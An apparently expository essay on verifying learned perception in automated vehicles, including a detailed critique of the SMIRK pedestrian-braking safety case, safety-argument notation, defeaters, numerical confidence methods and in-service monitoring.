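| Requirement on a detector | What testers can check on the whole car | What they can no longer tell |
|---|---|---|
| Detection in 95% of frames within 80 metres | Share of signs at which the car stops, and where it starts to brake | Whether it recognised the sign or copied the car ahead |
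| False signs in under 1% of frames | How often it brakes without a reason | How often it almost did |
| Position within 1.2 metres | Whether it ignores signs meant for other roads | How large the position error was |

Hoss and colleagues cite guidance from the American road safety agency NHTSA that makes a similar point. Perception outputs show how far away a car detects an obstacle and whether it gets the obstacle's class, size and position right. The car's path alone does not show this. A car that needs 15 metres to stop may avoid a pedestrian whether it first detects them at 20 metres or at 60, but detection at 20 metres leaves almost no margin for a wet road.

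Whole-vehicle tests therefore need to measure more than collisions. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) counts how often a car fails to brake when it should and how often it brakes hard unnecessarily. The study used a car with a separate detector, but the two counts need only the car's motion and the true positions of other road users, so they also work for end-to-end models. The study treats a collision as preventable only if the need to brake arose early enough, which at 54 km/h means at least 2.9 seconds before contact. Braking could not have prevented most collisions on the simulated routes, so counting collisions would have revealed little about the car's braking.

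Counts of "at-fault" collisions can also miss crashes caused by false detections. *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (2026) counts only scenes in which the front or side of the car hits something. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents the nuPlan benchmark, penalises only collisions for which the tested car could be responsible, such as hitting a vehicle in front. Such rules make sense when a simulated driver behind is careless, but if the car brakes for an object that isn't there and is hit from behind, the collision may not count. Testers then need a separate limit on unnecessary braking, because they can no longer count the false detections.

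A model can also reduce its collision count by driving less. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) adds a second planning stage to existing end-to-end models. In a test on 36 simulated routes, the full system had 10 collisions and completed 22 routes. Without the part that rewards progress, it had 2 collisions but completed only 15 routes. Testers should therefore report collisions per kilometre together with the share of routes completed.

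In the same study, the system had 10 collisions with an additional feasibility check based on boxes around objects, and 17 without it over nearly the same distance. If such a check uses its own detector, engineers can place the usual requirements on that detector. They would still have to show that the check catches the main model's dangerous plans and that the two do not fail in the same situations.

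Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest studying end-to-end models by making controlled changes to their inputs. For example, testers could run the same scene with and without a pedestrian at the roadside. If the planned path is the same in both, the model either missed the pedestrian or detected the pedestrian but did not change its plan. Moving the pedestrian into the lane would help show which. Lambertenghi and colleagues also want testers to compare the effects of simulated changes with those of corresponding changes in real scenes, since a model may react to the way a simulator draws a person. Only eight studies in their review examined end-to-end systems, compared with 29 on systems with separate modules.

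Whole-vehicle tests also yield less data than detector tests. A detector produces an output for every frame, and testers can measure its detection distance for every pedestrian, but a whole-vehicle test often produces only one pass or fail per encounter. *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* ran each model once on 913 simulated scenes. Even if a model had no at-fault collisions in any of them, and the scenes were independent and representative, the result would show with 95% confidence only that the model's at-fault collision rate is below about 0.33% per scene.

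A retrained end-to-end model also takes more work to check than a retrained detector, because old recordings are less useful. The new model may steer or brake differently, and the recordings then no longer show what its camera would have seen. Testers can still compare its planned paths with the human driver's, but the steering experiments showed that a model with a small average error can leave its lane. They have to repeat the closed-loop tests to support claims about how the new model drives.

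## Checking a complete published case: emergency braking for pedestrians

Companies rarely publish their safety cases, so outsiders can seldom check whether the requirements, test data and results fit together. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the learned component of SMIRK, a system that brakes for pedestrians. The paper reports that the component meets all its requirements, but its tables show that the component fails one requirement as written and very probably misses one of the three people in the verification data more often than the limit allows.

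### How SMIRK works

SMIRK runs only in Pro-SiVIC, one of the two simulators that Borg compared in the earlier study with PeVi, whose design SMIRK follows. RISE, the Swedish research institute that hosts the code, forbids its use in real vehicles. SMIRK decides whether to brake in five steps:

1. The radar reports an object, and SMIRK calculates how soon the car would hit it. If the answer is under four seconds, SMIRK continues.
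2. A YOLOv5 network with about 7.5 million weights looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image.
3. If it finds one, an out-of-distribution detector checks whether the pedestrian resembles the training images.
4. A few fixed rules check that the result is physically plausible, for example that the pedestrian is not flying.
5. If all the checks succeed, the car brakes at full power.

The out-of-distribution detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a smaller set of numbers (here 1,024) and then rebuilds it. It rebuilds pictures well if they resemble its training data and badly if they don't. If the mean squared difference between the original and the rebuilt picture exceeds 0.004, SMIRK rejects the object and leaves the braking to the driver. It then ignores that object for the rest of the encounter, even if later frames look normal. SMIRK switches the check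 off within 10 metres, where it proved unreliable.

Borg and colleagues deliberately chose a narrow operational design domain. The vehicle drives on a single-lane rural asphalt road in clear daylight, at no more than 70 km/h. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed.

### Requirements and reported results

The hazard analysis found two dangers, missing a pedestrian and braking for something else. From these, Borg and colleagues wrote six performance requirements. The table shows four of them with the results on the verification data:

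| Requirement | Limit | YOLOv5 alone | With the out-of-distribution detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy within 80 metres | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 metres | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False alarms per image within 80 metres | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five frames with two or more misses, within 80 metres | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The other two concern position and speed, and SMIRK meets both easily. The largest position error was 12.8 cm, against a limit of 50 cm, and the slowest image took 51.6 milliseconds to process, against a limit of 100. There are also four robustness requirements, under which the component must recognise upright pedestrians whatever their pose, size or appearance, and perform as required in every situation within the domain.

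The 80 metres make sense, because a car at 70 km/h covers 78 metres in four seconds. The percentages have a weaker basis. Borg and colleagues took the 93% from an example in the AMLAS guidance, rather than deriving it from a tolerable accident rate, and then checked by experiment that SMIRK could work with that figure.

### How the team divided the data

The simulator's catalogue has eight human figures. Borg and colleagues gave each figure to only one of the three data sets, so the testers would see people whom the developers had never used:

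| Data set | Pedestrians | Other objects |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, woman in business-casual clothes, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business-casual clothes | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Woman in business clothes, child, male road worker | Cube, pyramid |

Every figure went through the same 616 runs, crossing the road or walking along it at different speeds, angles and distances, while each shape had 20 runs. Engineers from the company Infotiv, who had not worked on the model, led the verification. Reviewers from the partner organisations also formally inspected the requirements and the data specification.

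The project's traceability matrix links the limit on misses to a single data requirement, that the images include all types of pedestrian. The images do include them, but that doesn't establish whether SMIRK has to stay within the limit for each type. The requirement on runs of five frames isn't linked to the data. The matrix also has no column for the data requirement in the text that there be images both with and without pedestrians.

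Finally, the team tested the whole system in 25 driving scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with shapes, then repeated all 38 with random changes of up to 10%. Borg and colleagues report that all 76 tests passed. On its page *SMIRK and MoreSMIRK datasets*, AI Sweden, which hosts the images, describes the safety argument and its evidence as "proof" that the component achieved its safety goals.

### The limit that changed from 1% to 3%

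The fourth requirement in the results table is that, in at least 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, no pedestrian is missed in more than 20% of the frames. One frame in five is exactly 20%, so a sequence fails if any pedestrian is missed in two or more frames.

In the test results, the limit is 3%. SMIRK failed in 3,499 of 152,090 sequences, or 2.3%, which is below 3% but more than twice the limit in the requirement. Borg and colleagues don't explain the difference. It may be a typo or a leftover from an earlier draft. The formal inspections would not have caught it, because they covered the specifications and not the test results.

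YOLOv5 alone would have met this requirement, with 0.13%, but it raised too many false alarms, which is why SMIRK needs the out-of-distribution detector. So neither version meets all the requirements as written, because SMIRK fails on false alarms without the detector and on repeated misses with it.

### What "accuracy" measured

The testers calculated accuracy as the number of hits divided by the number of all images within 80 metres:

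149,214 / 158,066 = 94.4%

Of those images, 5,880 show no pedestrian, so they cannot produce a hit. Even a perfect detector would therefore score only 152,186 / 158,066 = 96.3%. SMIRK detected the pedestrian in 98.0% of the images that show one, so the published figure understates its performance.

That error is harmless here, but in a data set where more than 7% of the images were of empty road, a perfect detector would fail the requirement. Dividing by all the images also makes the miss rate look slightly lower than it was. Within 50 metres, SMIRK missed the pedestrian in 2,927 of 92,592 images, or 3.2%, but only 87,012 of those images show a pedestrian, so the rate was 3.4%.

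### What the out-of-distribution detector cost

Within 80 metres, the out-of-distribution detector changed the number of errors as follows:

| | YOLOv5 alone | With the detector | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 330 | 23 | −307 |
| Misses | 210 | 2,972 | +2,762 |

The detector added nine misses for every false alarm it removed from SMIRK. This ratio makes the detector look worse than it is, because the verification data contain about 200 images of pedestrians for every image of a cube or pyramid. On the roughly 1,000 images of shapes, YOLOv5 alone raised about 456 false alarms, and the detector removed them all. Borg and colleagues also had reason to worry about false alarms, because a driver can still brake for a pedestrian whom SMIRK misses but can do little when the car brakes hard for no reason.

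The added misses are very unevenly distributed, however. Counted over all distances, they were:

| Figure | Misses by YOLOv5 alone | Misses with the detector | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road worker | 54 | 2,600 | 2,546 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 | 203 |
| Woman | 74 | 87 | 13 |

The road worker accounts for 92% of the added misses. The paper's results list him under "male pedestrians", and he is the only man in the verification data.

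All the added misses occurred within 50 metres, since the number of misses in that range also rose by 2,762, from 165 to 2,927. (One of the paper's tables has 2,972 here, but another table and the number of hits confirm 2,927.) SMIRK therefore missed the road worker in at least 2,546 images taken within 50 metres. To turn this into a rate, we need to know how many such images show him, which the paper does not state. Because every figure went through the same runs, it is reasonable to assume that each appears in a third of the 87,012 images:

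2,546 / 29,004 = 8.8%

If the 54 images in which YOLOv5 itself missed the pedestrian were also within 50 metres, the rate is 9.0%. With the paper's own denominator, which includes images without a pedestrian, the rate is between 8.2% and 8.4%. All of these rates exceed the 7% limit.

The paper does report how many images show the child within 50 metres (28,964), so we can check the assumption of equal shares against that number. To meet the limit, the road worker would have to appear in at least 36,371 such images, a quarter more. That is unlikely, because the two walked the same routes at the same speeds.

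The overall rate of 3.2% passes because SMIRK rarely missed the other two figures. Borg and colleagues chose children as the weak group to check, calling them the most troublesome slice, and showed that SMIRK meets the limits for them. Over all distances, SMIRK missed the child most often, but 4,035 of those 4,329 misses happened more than 80 metres away, where the requirements do not apply. Within 50 metres, SMIRK missed the road worker about ten times as often as the child.

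### Why the road worker?

The probable cause is the road worker's clothing. The autoencoder was trained on three adults in casual and business clothes. The two adults in the internal test data wore similar styles, and the detector added only 20 misses for them within 80 metres. The road worker was the first adult in different clothes, so the detector may have been working as intended when it rejected him for not resembling the training data.

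In that case, two of SMIRK's requirements conflict. Under one, the component must reject false detections that do not resemble the training data. Under the other, it must recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance. A pedestrian unlike those in the training data falls under both. The team could reduce the conflict by training the autoencoder on many more kinds of people, but the catalogue has only eight human figures.

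The misses also seem to come in long runs. If they had been scattered at random over the road worker's images within 50 metres, about 1,960 five-frame sequences would contain two or more misses. The testers counted 3,499 such sequences for all pedestrian figures, and the misses of the woman and the child are too few to explain the difference. Long runs would be expected if the misses depend on the person rather than on the particular frame.

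This problem appeared in Borg and colleagues' data only because they kept all images of each figure in the same set. If they had split the images at random, the autoencoder would have trained on the road worker too, and the testers would probably have seen nothing unusual. However, nobody calculated the miss rate for each figure within the range where the limit applies.

### The driving scenarios

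In the driving tests, SMIRK braked every time for the road worker, who appears in four of the 25 scenarios and in their four randomised copies. This is weak evidence that the misses do no harm, because if SMIRK failed to brake for 9% of road workers, it would still have a 47% chance of passing eight independent tests.

The 25 scenarios were selected from 2,430 possible combinations of figure, starting point, distance, speed, walking direction and car speed. Borg and colleagues state that the scenarios cover every pair of values, but this is impossible unless they excluded some pairs. Six figures and five walking directions make 30 pairs, and each scenario covers only one of them. The published scenarios cover 21 of the 30. In the nine missing pairs, the figure walks straight towards or straight away from the car.

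The paper lists no exclusions, though some would be reasonable. A pedestrian beside the road who walks parallel to it will never be hit, so there is nothing to test. But this doesn't explain all the gaps. No scenario has the road worker standing still or starting in the middle of the road, where road workers are often found. In the 13 scenarios with shapes, every shape moves in from the side, so SMIRK was never tested on the equivalent of a traffic cone standing in its lane.

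The car also started at 21 km/h or less in 12 of the 25 scenarios with pedestrians, although SMIRK is meant to work at up to 70 km/h. One scenario listed as "fast", meaning 15 to 20 m/s, started at 3.73 m/s.

Two scenarios ended in a collision and still passed, because the test only required SMIRK to start braking:

| | First collision | Second collision |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the pedestrian at the start | 20 metres | 15 metres |
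| Speed of the car at the start | 16.00 m/s | 11.00 m/s |
| Speed at impact | 15.99 m/s | 3.11 m/s |

Borg and colleagues explain that the pedestrians started close to the car and, in the first scenario, ran towards it, but this may not be the whole explanation. At a braking rate of 7.5 m/s², a car travelling at 16 m/s stops in 17 metres. If it had braked at once, it would have slowed to about 4.8 m/s before hitting a pedestrian running towards it at 3 m/s. In fact, it lost almost no speed. In the second scenario, the car needed only about 8 metres to stop and had 15.

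Both results suggest that the brakes took effect late. The paper reports zero delay for every scenario, but that delay is the time between the radar's first warning and the command to brake, so it would not reveal a late radar warning or slow brakes. SMIRK's main safety requirement has the stated purpose of stopping the car and avoiding a collision where possible. If the testers had compared each impact speed with the lowest one achievable, they would have had to explain these two collisions before recording a pass.

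### How much evidence 208,884 images provide

The verification data contain 208,884 images, but these come from far fewer runs:

3 figures × 616 runs + 2 shapes × 20 runs = 1,888 runs

That makes about 110 images per run, taken a tenth of a second apart. As with the stop signs in the section on the number of tests, related images provide much less evidence than the same number of independent ones. The runs also resemble each other, because the car stood still in all of them and almost nothing in the background changed except the clouds.

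SMIRK is required to recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance, but even the number of runs is misleading here, because they used only three pedestrian figures. If SMIRK had met the limit for all three, and they were a random sample of the people it might encounter, the zero-failure formula would rule out with 95% confidence only that SMIRK exceeds the limit for more than 63% of people. More images of the same three figures would not lower that bound.

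### What the authors concede

Borg and colleagues acknowledge many of SMIRK's weaknesses, including trouble with distant children and with people only partly in the picture. With the out-of-distribution detector, SMIRK missed 226 of 1,031 pedestrians (22%) who touched the edge of the image. They call this an expected result and conclude that SMIRK still meets its robustness requirements. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the requirement to perform as specified in all situations, since a person at the edge of the image may be about to step in front of the car. At 10 metres from the camera, the edge of its view is only about 4 metres to the side.

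Borg and colleagues also concede that a simulator provides a poor range of things other than pedestrians, because it contains only what someone has put there. SMIRK uses five geometric shapes in place of the dogs, postboxes and shadows found on a real road. All the pedestrians have the same radar signature, and all the shapes share another, so the driving tests might have had different results with more realistic radar. They recommend repeating the tests in other simulators and on real test tracks.

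The safety case also depends on assumptions outside the learned component. RISE states that the project assumes full compliance with ISO 26262, the standard on faults, and provides no assurance for the external software tools it used. The industrial partners were reluctant to have their names on anything that might imply liability, so the project removed most of the information about who contributed what. Borg and colleagues accept that this weakens the study.

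### Corrections and further checks

The difference between 1% and 3% remained through several versions of the paper. The first preprint of *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, from April 2022, already required 99% of sequences to pass. The 2023 journal version still has 99% in the requirement and 3% in the test results. The front page of the code repository lists no corrections. When the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms last recorded the repository, nobody had changed it for more than two years, and it had no open issues.

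SMIRK's developers built it to demonstrate how to assemble a safety case, and these errors don't show that they were unusually careless. Most could be fixed with a corrected limit, a few more scenarios and a results table for each pedestrian figure. The road worker is a more serious problem, because the team would have to retrain the out-of-distribution detector or loosen its threshold, then repeat the verification with figures it had not used before.

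Outsiders can find such errors only because Borg and colleagues published the requirements word for word, the number of hits and misses for each group, and the outcome of every driving scenario with a pedestrian. If they had published only the percentages, SMIRK would have appeared to pass with a miss rate of 3.2%, and nobody could have traced the misses to one man. They also released the code and 185 GB of labelled images, so anyone can count the road worker's misses within 50 metres and replace the estimate of 9% with an exact figure.

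## Judging whether the evidence is enough

An assessor of a safety case like SMIRK's has to check the reasoning as well as the results, because test results can be accurate without supporting the safety claim.

### A safety argument for one requirement

Engineers build a safety argument by breaking a claim into smaller claims until they can support each one with evidence. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes the Goal Structuring Notation, the most common way to draw such arguments. A claim is a statement that is true or false. A strategy explains how smaller claims support a larger one, and evidence, such as a test report, supports a claim directly. An assumption is a statement that the argument relies on but does not support.

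This short argument covers the first stop-sign requirement. It follows the example by Paterson and colleagues, but the test results are invented:

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Main claim | On British roads, the detector finds any stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in at least 95% of frames within 80 metres |
| Strategy | Test the detector on recorded images and show that the test resembles real driving |
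| Claim A | The test images represent what the car's camera will see |
| Evidence for A | A comparable camera with the same resolution; foreign signs removed; synthetic rain added |
| Claim B | The detector finds the sign in at least 95% of the test frames |
| Evidence for B | 96.2% of 20,000 frames, recorded at 500 signs |
| Claim C | The detector in the car performs as well as the one in the test |
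| Evidence for C | 96.0% when testers repeat the test on the car's own computer |
| Assumption | 95% is strict enough to keep missed stop signs acceptably rare |

An assessor could start with the assumption and ask how the developers derived the 95%, since a detector that reaches it can still miss one sign in 20 completely.

Claim A is doubtful because the images come from Germany. British drivers expect stop signs on the left-hand side of the road, but the stop signs that remain after the German signs are removed are still on the right. The developers also need to show that the detector responds to synthetic rain as it does to real rain.

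For claim B, the assessor should ask how the testers measured "correct location", since overlapping boxes in an image do not guarantee the right position on the road. The effective sample is also smaller than the number of frames. If the detector finds each sign either in every frame or in none, 96.2% means it missed 19 of the 500 signs. With 95% confidence, this result rules out only detection rates below about 94.5%, so the test would not demonstrate the required 95%.

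Claim C covers the car's computer, but not a dirty windscreen, a camera knocked out of alignment or next year's software.

### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

Assessors can record each of these doubts as a defeater, a reason why a step in the argument might fail. There are two kinds. A rebutting defeater is evidence against a claim, such as a second test in which the detector found the signs in only 93% of frames. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false. For example, the images came from Germany, but the detector may still work well in Britain.

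Developers can answer this defeater by recording 500 signs in Britain, or they can limit the claim to German roads. If they cannot fully answer a defeater, someone has to accept the residual doubt as a risk before the car goes on sale. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adds that if the doubt is significant and nobody can remove or mitigate it, the safety case has failed.

Defeaters are central to Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Bloomfield and Rushby. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) calls for arguments that are mainly deductive, meaning that the smaller claims, if true, guarantee the larger one. The stop-sign argument does not meet this standard, because claims A, B and C could all be true even if many labels in the test images were wrong. It needs another claim, that the labels are correct. The method also requires developers to search for defeaters until they can think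 of no new information that would change the conclusion, and to record the defeaters they have answered.

The method does not specify how much residual doubt is acceptable. Developers and assessors have to decide that for each system.

### From missed frames to crashes

Developers could also replace the assumption about the 95% with a claim and support it using the "missing link" method of Salay and colleagues. The method starts with the rate of crashes caused by perception errors and divides it among dangerous patterns of errors. It then splits each pattern according to the conditions that make perception harder, until every remaining claim is about something testers can measure, such as a miss rate per frame. Formulas connect the levels, so engineers can calculate how a change in a miss rate affects the crash rate.

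Their worked example is a lidar detector in a car that approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h. An approach lasts at most 55 frames, and a crash requires at least 14 misses. If misses are independent and the miss rate per frame is p, then

P(at least 14 misses) = Σ C(55, m) pᵐ (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵐ, summed from m = 14 to 55

Salay and colleagues insert an upper confidence limit for p, calculated separately for ordinary and crowded scenes:

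| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit for the miss rate | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Probability of at least 14 misses | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Upper limit for the share of scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |

Weighting by the last row gives a crash probability of about 10⁻⁴ per approach. Crowded scenes contribute 89% of it, although the detector missed fewer cars in them. Their share is high because 67 frames leave a lot of uncertainty about the miss rate. With as many crowded frames as ordinary ones and the same measured rate, the crash probability would fall almost ninefold. A team can use this method to see where more test data would help most.

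The final result in the paper is a probability of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame, which is less safe than it sounds. Salay and colleagues assume that the car approaches a stopped car every 500 metres, so the result corresponds to one crash in about 5,000 km. It is meant as an upper bound, and they make it cautious by assuming that 14 misses always cause a crash.

Even so, the bound may be too low. The formula Salay and colleagues use for the upper limit is unreliable for crowded scenes, because the detector missed only three cars there. An exact calculation gives a limit of 15.4% instead of 11.0%, which changes the result to one crash in about 310 km. They also concede that misses of unusual cars are not independent, because a detector that misses such a car once will probably keep missing it. If one stopped car in 10,000 were invisible to the detector, that alone would double the original crash rate.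 The example also covers only one pattern of errors and does not estimate the risk from others.

### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

A detection rate of 80% means more after 1,000 tests than after ten. Subjective logic expresses this with three numbers that add up to one: belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. After r successes and s failures, they are

b = r / (r + s + 2)

d = s / (r + s + 2)

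u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The expected success rate is b + a × u, where a is the rate an assessor would assume without any data, often 0.5. For a stop-sign detector, this gives:

| Signs found | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tests yet | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 8 of 10 | 8/12 | 2/12 | 2/12 | 75% |
| 800 of 1,000 | 800/1,002 | 200/1,002 | 2/1,002 | 79.9% |

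Herd and colleagues use these numbers in CUBICS, which keeps a separate opinion for each situation. They first simulated a component with known failure rates in eight situations, and after 5,000 cycles the estimates had come close to the true rates. They then applied the method to a YOLOv12 detector and a public set of driving images. These are some of the results for people:

| Situation | Found | Missed | Expected recall | Uncertainty |
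|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The overall recall doesn't show how badly the detector did in fog at dawn or dusk. Herd and colleagues got an expected recall of 65.3% both when they treated all images as one group and when they combined the opinions for all situations, but the uncertainty was 21 times higher with the second method. They list fog at dawn or dusk among the situations where recall "appears adequate" and the team mainly needs more data, but their own table shows that the detector missed 17 of 22 people in those conditions.

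The uncertainty of 0.083 depends only on the number of observations, and it is easy to misread as a small margin of error. For 5 successes in 22 observations, a standard 95% confidence interval is about 8% to 45%, and even that is too narrow if several of the people appeared in the same image.

With very little data, the result depends mostly on the starting assumption. The test images contained a single truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. Yet the expected recall is 33%, entirely because of the assumed rate of 0.5. Herd and colleagues also acknowledge that they count missing a distant, half-hidden person the same as missing someone directly in front of the car.

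### Objections to numerical confidence

Numbers become harder to defend when engineers combine them across a whole safety argument. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) reviewed twelve techniques for doing this. They looked for examples in which each technique gives an implausible answer, modifying its inventors' own examples where possible, and found them for nine of the twelve. Only two of the techniques came with any empirical assessment, and the usual evidence was a single example with a plausible result.

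Some of the techniques use weighted averages. Suppose an assessor has full confidence in claims B and C of the stop-sign argument but none in claim A, because the images come from the wrong country. With equal weights, the average is 67%, even though the test provides very little evidence about British roads without claim A.

One response is to use numbers only where there is something to count. Herd and colleagues estimate the failure rate of a component and expect qualitative reasoning to cover much of the remaining safety case. This avoids invented ratings, but it does not protect against wrong labels or unrepresentative images. Their mathematics of belief, disbelief and uncertainty does not guarantee a sound result either, since two of the nine techniques with a counterexample also use it.

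In Assurance 2.0, assessors check that the argument is sound before they assign any probabilities. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) repeats the view of Assurance 2.0's developers that no single measurement can express confidence. Another option is to use a method that needs fewer numbers from assessors, such as conservative Bayesian inference.

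An assessor who approves a safety case without calculating confidence has still decided that the remaining doubts are small enough, and colleagues may find this judgement harder to challenge if it is not written down as a number. But Graydon and Holloway want controlled experiments or historical studies before anyone relies on calculated confidence to put a critical system into service.

### The dispute over safety cases

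Some critics object to safety cases altogether. The best known is Nancy Leveson, an engineering professor at MIT, who argues that they encourage confirmation bias. Engineers who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and may overlook evidence that it isn't.

The standard example is the British Nimrod aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) recounts that Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case was "riddled with errors" and had missed the key dangers. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses the same accident to illustrate a "paperwork culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it safe.

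Leveson has also written that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson disputes this in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. Simply comparing industries cannot settle the matter, because drilling for oil at sea is more dangerous than most work, however it is regulated.

Researchers who work on safety cases accept part of the criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), in *Safety Cases*, deny that developers always write them at the end of a project, but consider the risk of confirmation bias credible. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research showing that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* replies that assessors would be just as prone to it without a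 safety case. That is plausible for assessors, but Leveson's point also concerns the engineers who write the argument.

Defenders propose explicit counter-evidence and independent review as remedies. Engineers can record counter-evidence as defeaters, which are written reasons their argument could be wrong. Many published examples leave defeaters out. The literature search for *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) often found partial safety cases without a single defeater, and ended with six usable arguments.

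### How many flaws reviewers find

Independent reviewers usually know less about the system than its developers, and they may have a lot to read. Yu and colleagues mention that a safety case for air traffic control can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers who struggle to find the argument in so much material may comment mainly on how it is presented.

Two reviewers can also find very different flaws. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, had two people independently read three real safety arguments:

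| Safety argument | First reviewer | Second reviewer | Found by both | Distinct flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller vertical distances between aircraft | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Air traffic management across Europe | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| Radioactive waste storage | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

(The first reviewer reported a third flaw in the waste storage argument, but both later agreed that the reasoning was valid.)

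The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both reviewers missed. In the first argument, the second reviewer found 4 of the first reviewer's 15 flaws, or 27%. If the 18 flaws the second reviewer found were also 27% of all the flaws, the total would be about 68, more than twice the 29 that the two found together. This estimate is probably too high, because the first reviewer stopped marking one repeated mistake after the first few times, but a single reviewer is clearly not enough.

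Reviewers can also check each other's work. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), two reviewers each took one branch of a Google DeepMind safety case, listed its defeaters and then criticised the other's findings. They found an incomplete main claim, poorly defined terms and unresolved defeaters.

Tests with planted flaws give a more direct measure, because the experimenters know how many flaws there are. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026), a language model found nearly all the defects that researchers had inserted into small arguments of three to ten elements. But it also flagged 11 of 112 correct arguments, and for 6.2% of them its verdict changed between identical requests. The defects were structural, such as claims that support each other in a circle, and a conventional program could detect them reliably.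 The arguments were also not safety cases, so the experiment does not show whether the model would detect that the images in a safety case came from the wrong country.

Yu and colleagues tested four language models as reviewers of actual assurance cases, a broader category that includes safety cases. The models found some real problems but also reported others that didn't exist and made comments too general to be useful. Developers have since released much stronger models, so these results probably understate what such reviewers can do now.

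### What to repeat after a change

A safety case describes one version of a component in one operational design domain. When either changes, the traceability matrix helps a team decide which evidence it can keep. For the stop-sign detector:

| Change | What the team must repeat | What it can keep |
|---|---|---|
| Developers retrain the model | All three measurements in every condition, and the checks on the whole vehicle | The requirements, and the verification recordings if nobody has used them to improve the model |
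| The car gets a new camera | The same measurements and vehicle checks, with recordings from the new camera | The requirements, if the frame rate and range stay the same, and the surveyed sign positions |
| The domain expands from country roads to towns | The derivation of the requirements, then all measurements and vehicle checks in towns | The results for country roads, if the detector is unchanged |

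Retraining affects every row of the matrix, even if the developers only wanted to reduce false signs. With Salay and colleagues' method, the structure of the argument and the test data remain valid, so testers usually only have to measure the miss rates per frame again and use the formulas to update the crash rate. Sometimes they have to recalculate the exposure too. For example, if a car avoided busy roads because its old detector performed badly there, and engineers remove this restriction for a better detector, the car will encounter crowded scenes more often.

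A better average does not show that the new version is safer for everyone. Suppose testers run both versions on the same 10,000 recorded encounters:

| | Encounters | Missed by the old version | Missed by the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 9,000 | 45 | 20 |
| Cyclists | 1,000 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 10,000 | 50 | 35 |

Suppose a new version of a perception model lowers the overall miss rate from 0.5% to 0.35% but triples the rate for cyclists. To check whether the increase is due to chance, testers can compare the two versions' results for each cyclist. The new version detects 2 of the 5 cyclists that the old one missed, but misses 12 that the old one detected. If the versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur only about 1.3% of the time. The team should treat the increase as real and review the recordings of the 12 newly missed cyclists. If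 it checks many groups this way, some will look worse by chance, so any group that looks worse needs a second test on new recordings.

### Monitoring in service

Cars in use encounter pedestrians in conditions and proportions that test data can only approximate. A fleet of 10,000 cars that each pass 100 pedestrians a day would have a million encounters daily. But if a detector misses a pedestrian on the pavement and nothing happens, its output looks the same as it would on an empty road.

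Developers can find some of these misses indirectly. If the detector first reports a pedestrian 15 metres ahead on a straight road, it probably missed the same person in earlier frames. A radar may report an object that the camera missed, or a human driver may brake before the system does. If every sensor misses a person and no driver reacts, none of these signs appears, so the number of misses found is only a lower limit on the true number.

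Paterson and colleagues distinguish online from offline monitoring. Online monitoring compares the component's performance with its requirements during use, so the system can switch to another component or mode if necessary. Offline monitoring checks whether the requirements themselves are still suitable. For example, staff at a hospital that used an AI system to help diagnose prostate cancer found that it could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, a danger that the original hazard analysis had not included.

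Field data also need reliable information about the conditions in which they were collected. When the conditions are uncertain, Herd and colleagues divide an observation among several categories. If there is an 80% probability that it was raining during a miss, they add 0.8 of a miss to the rainy category and 0.2 to the dry one. But when they deliberately mislabelled some results from clear days as fog at dawn, the detector's estimated performance in fog improved, even though the detector was the same. The effect was stronger than in a category with plenty of data, so such errors distort estimates most where data are scarce.

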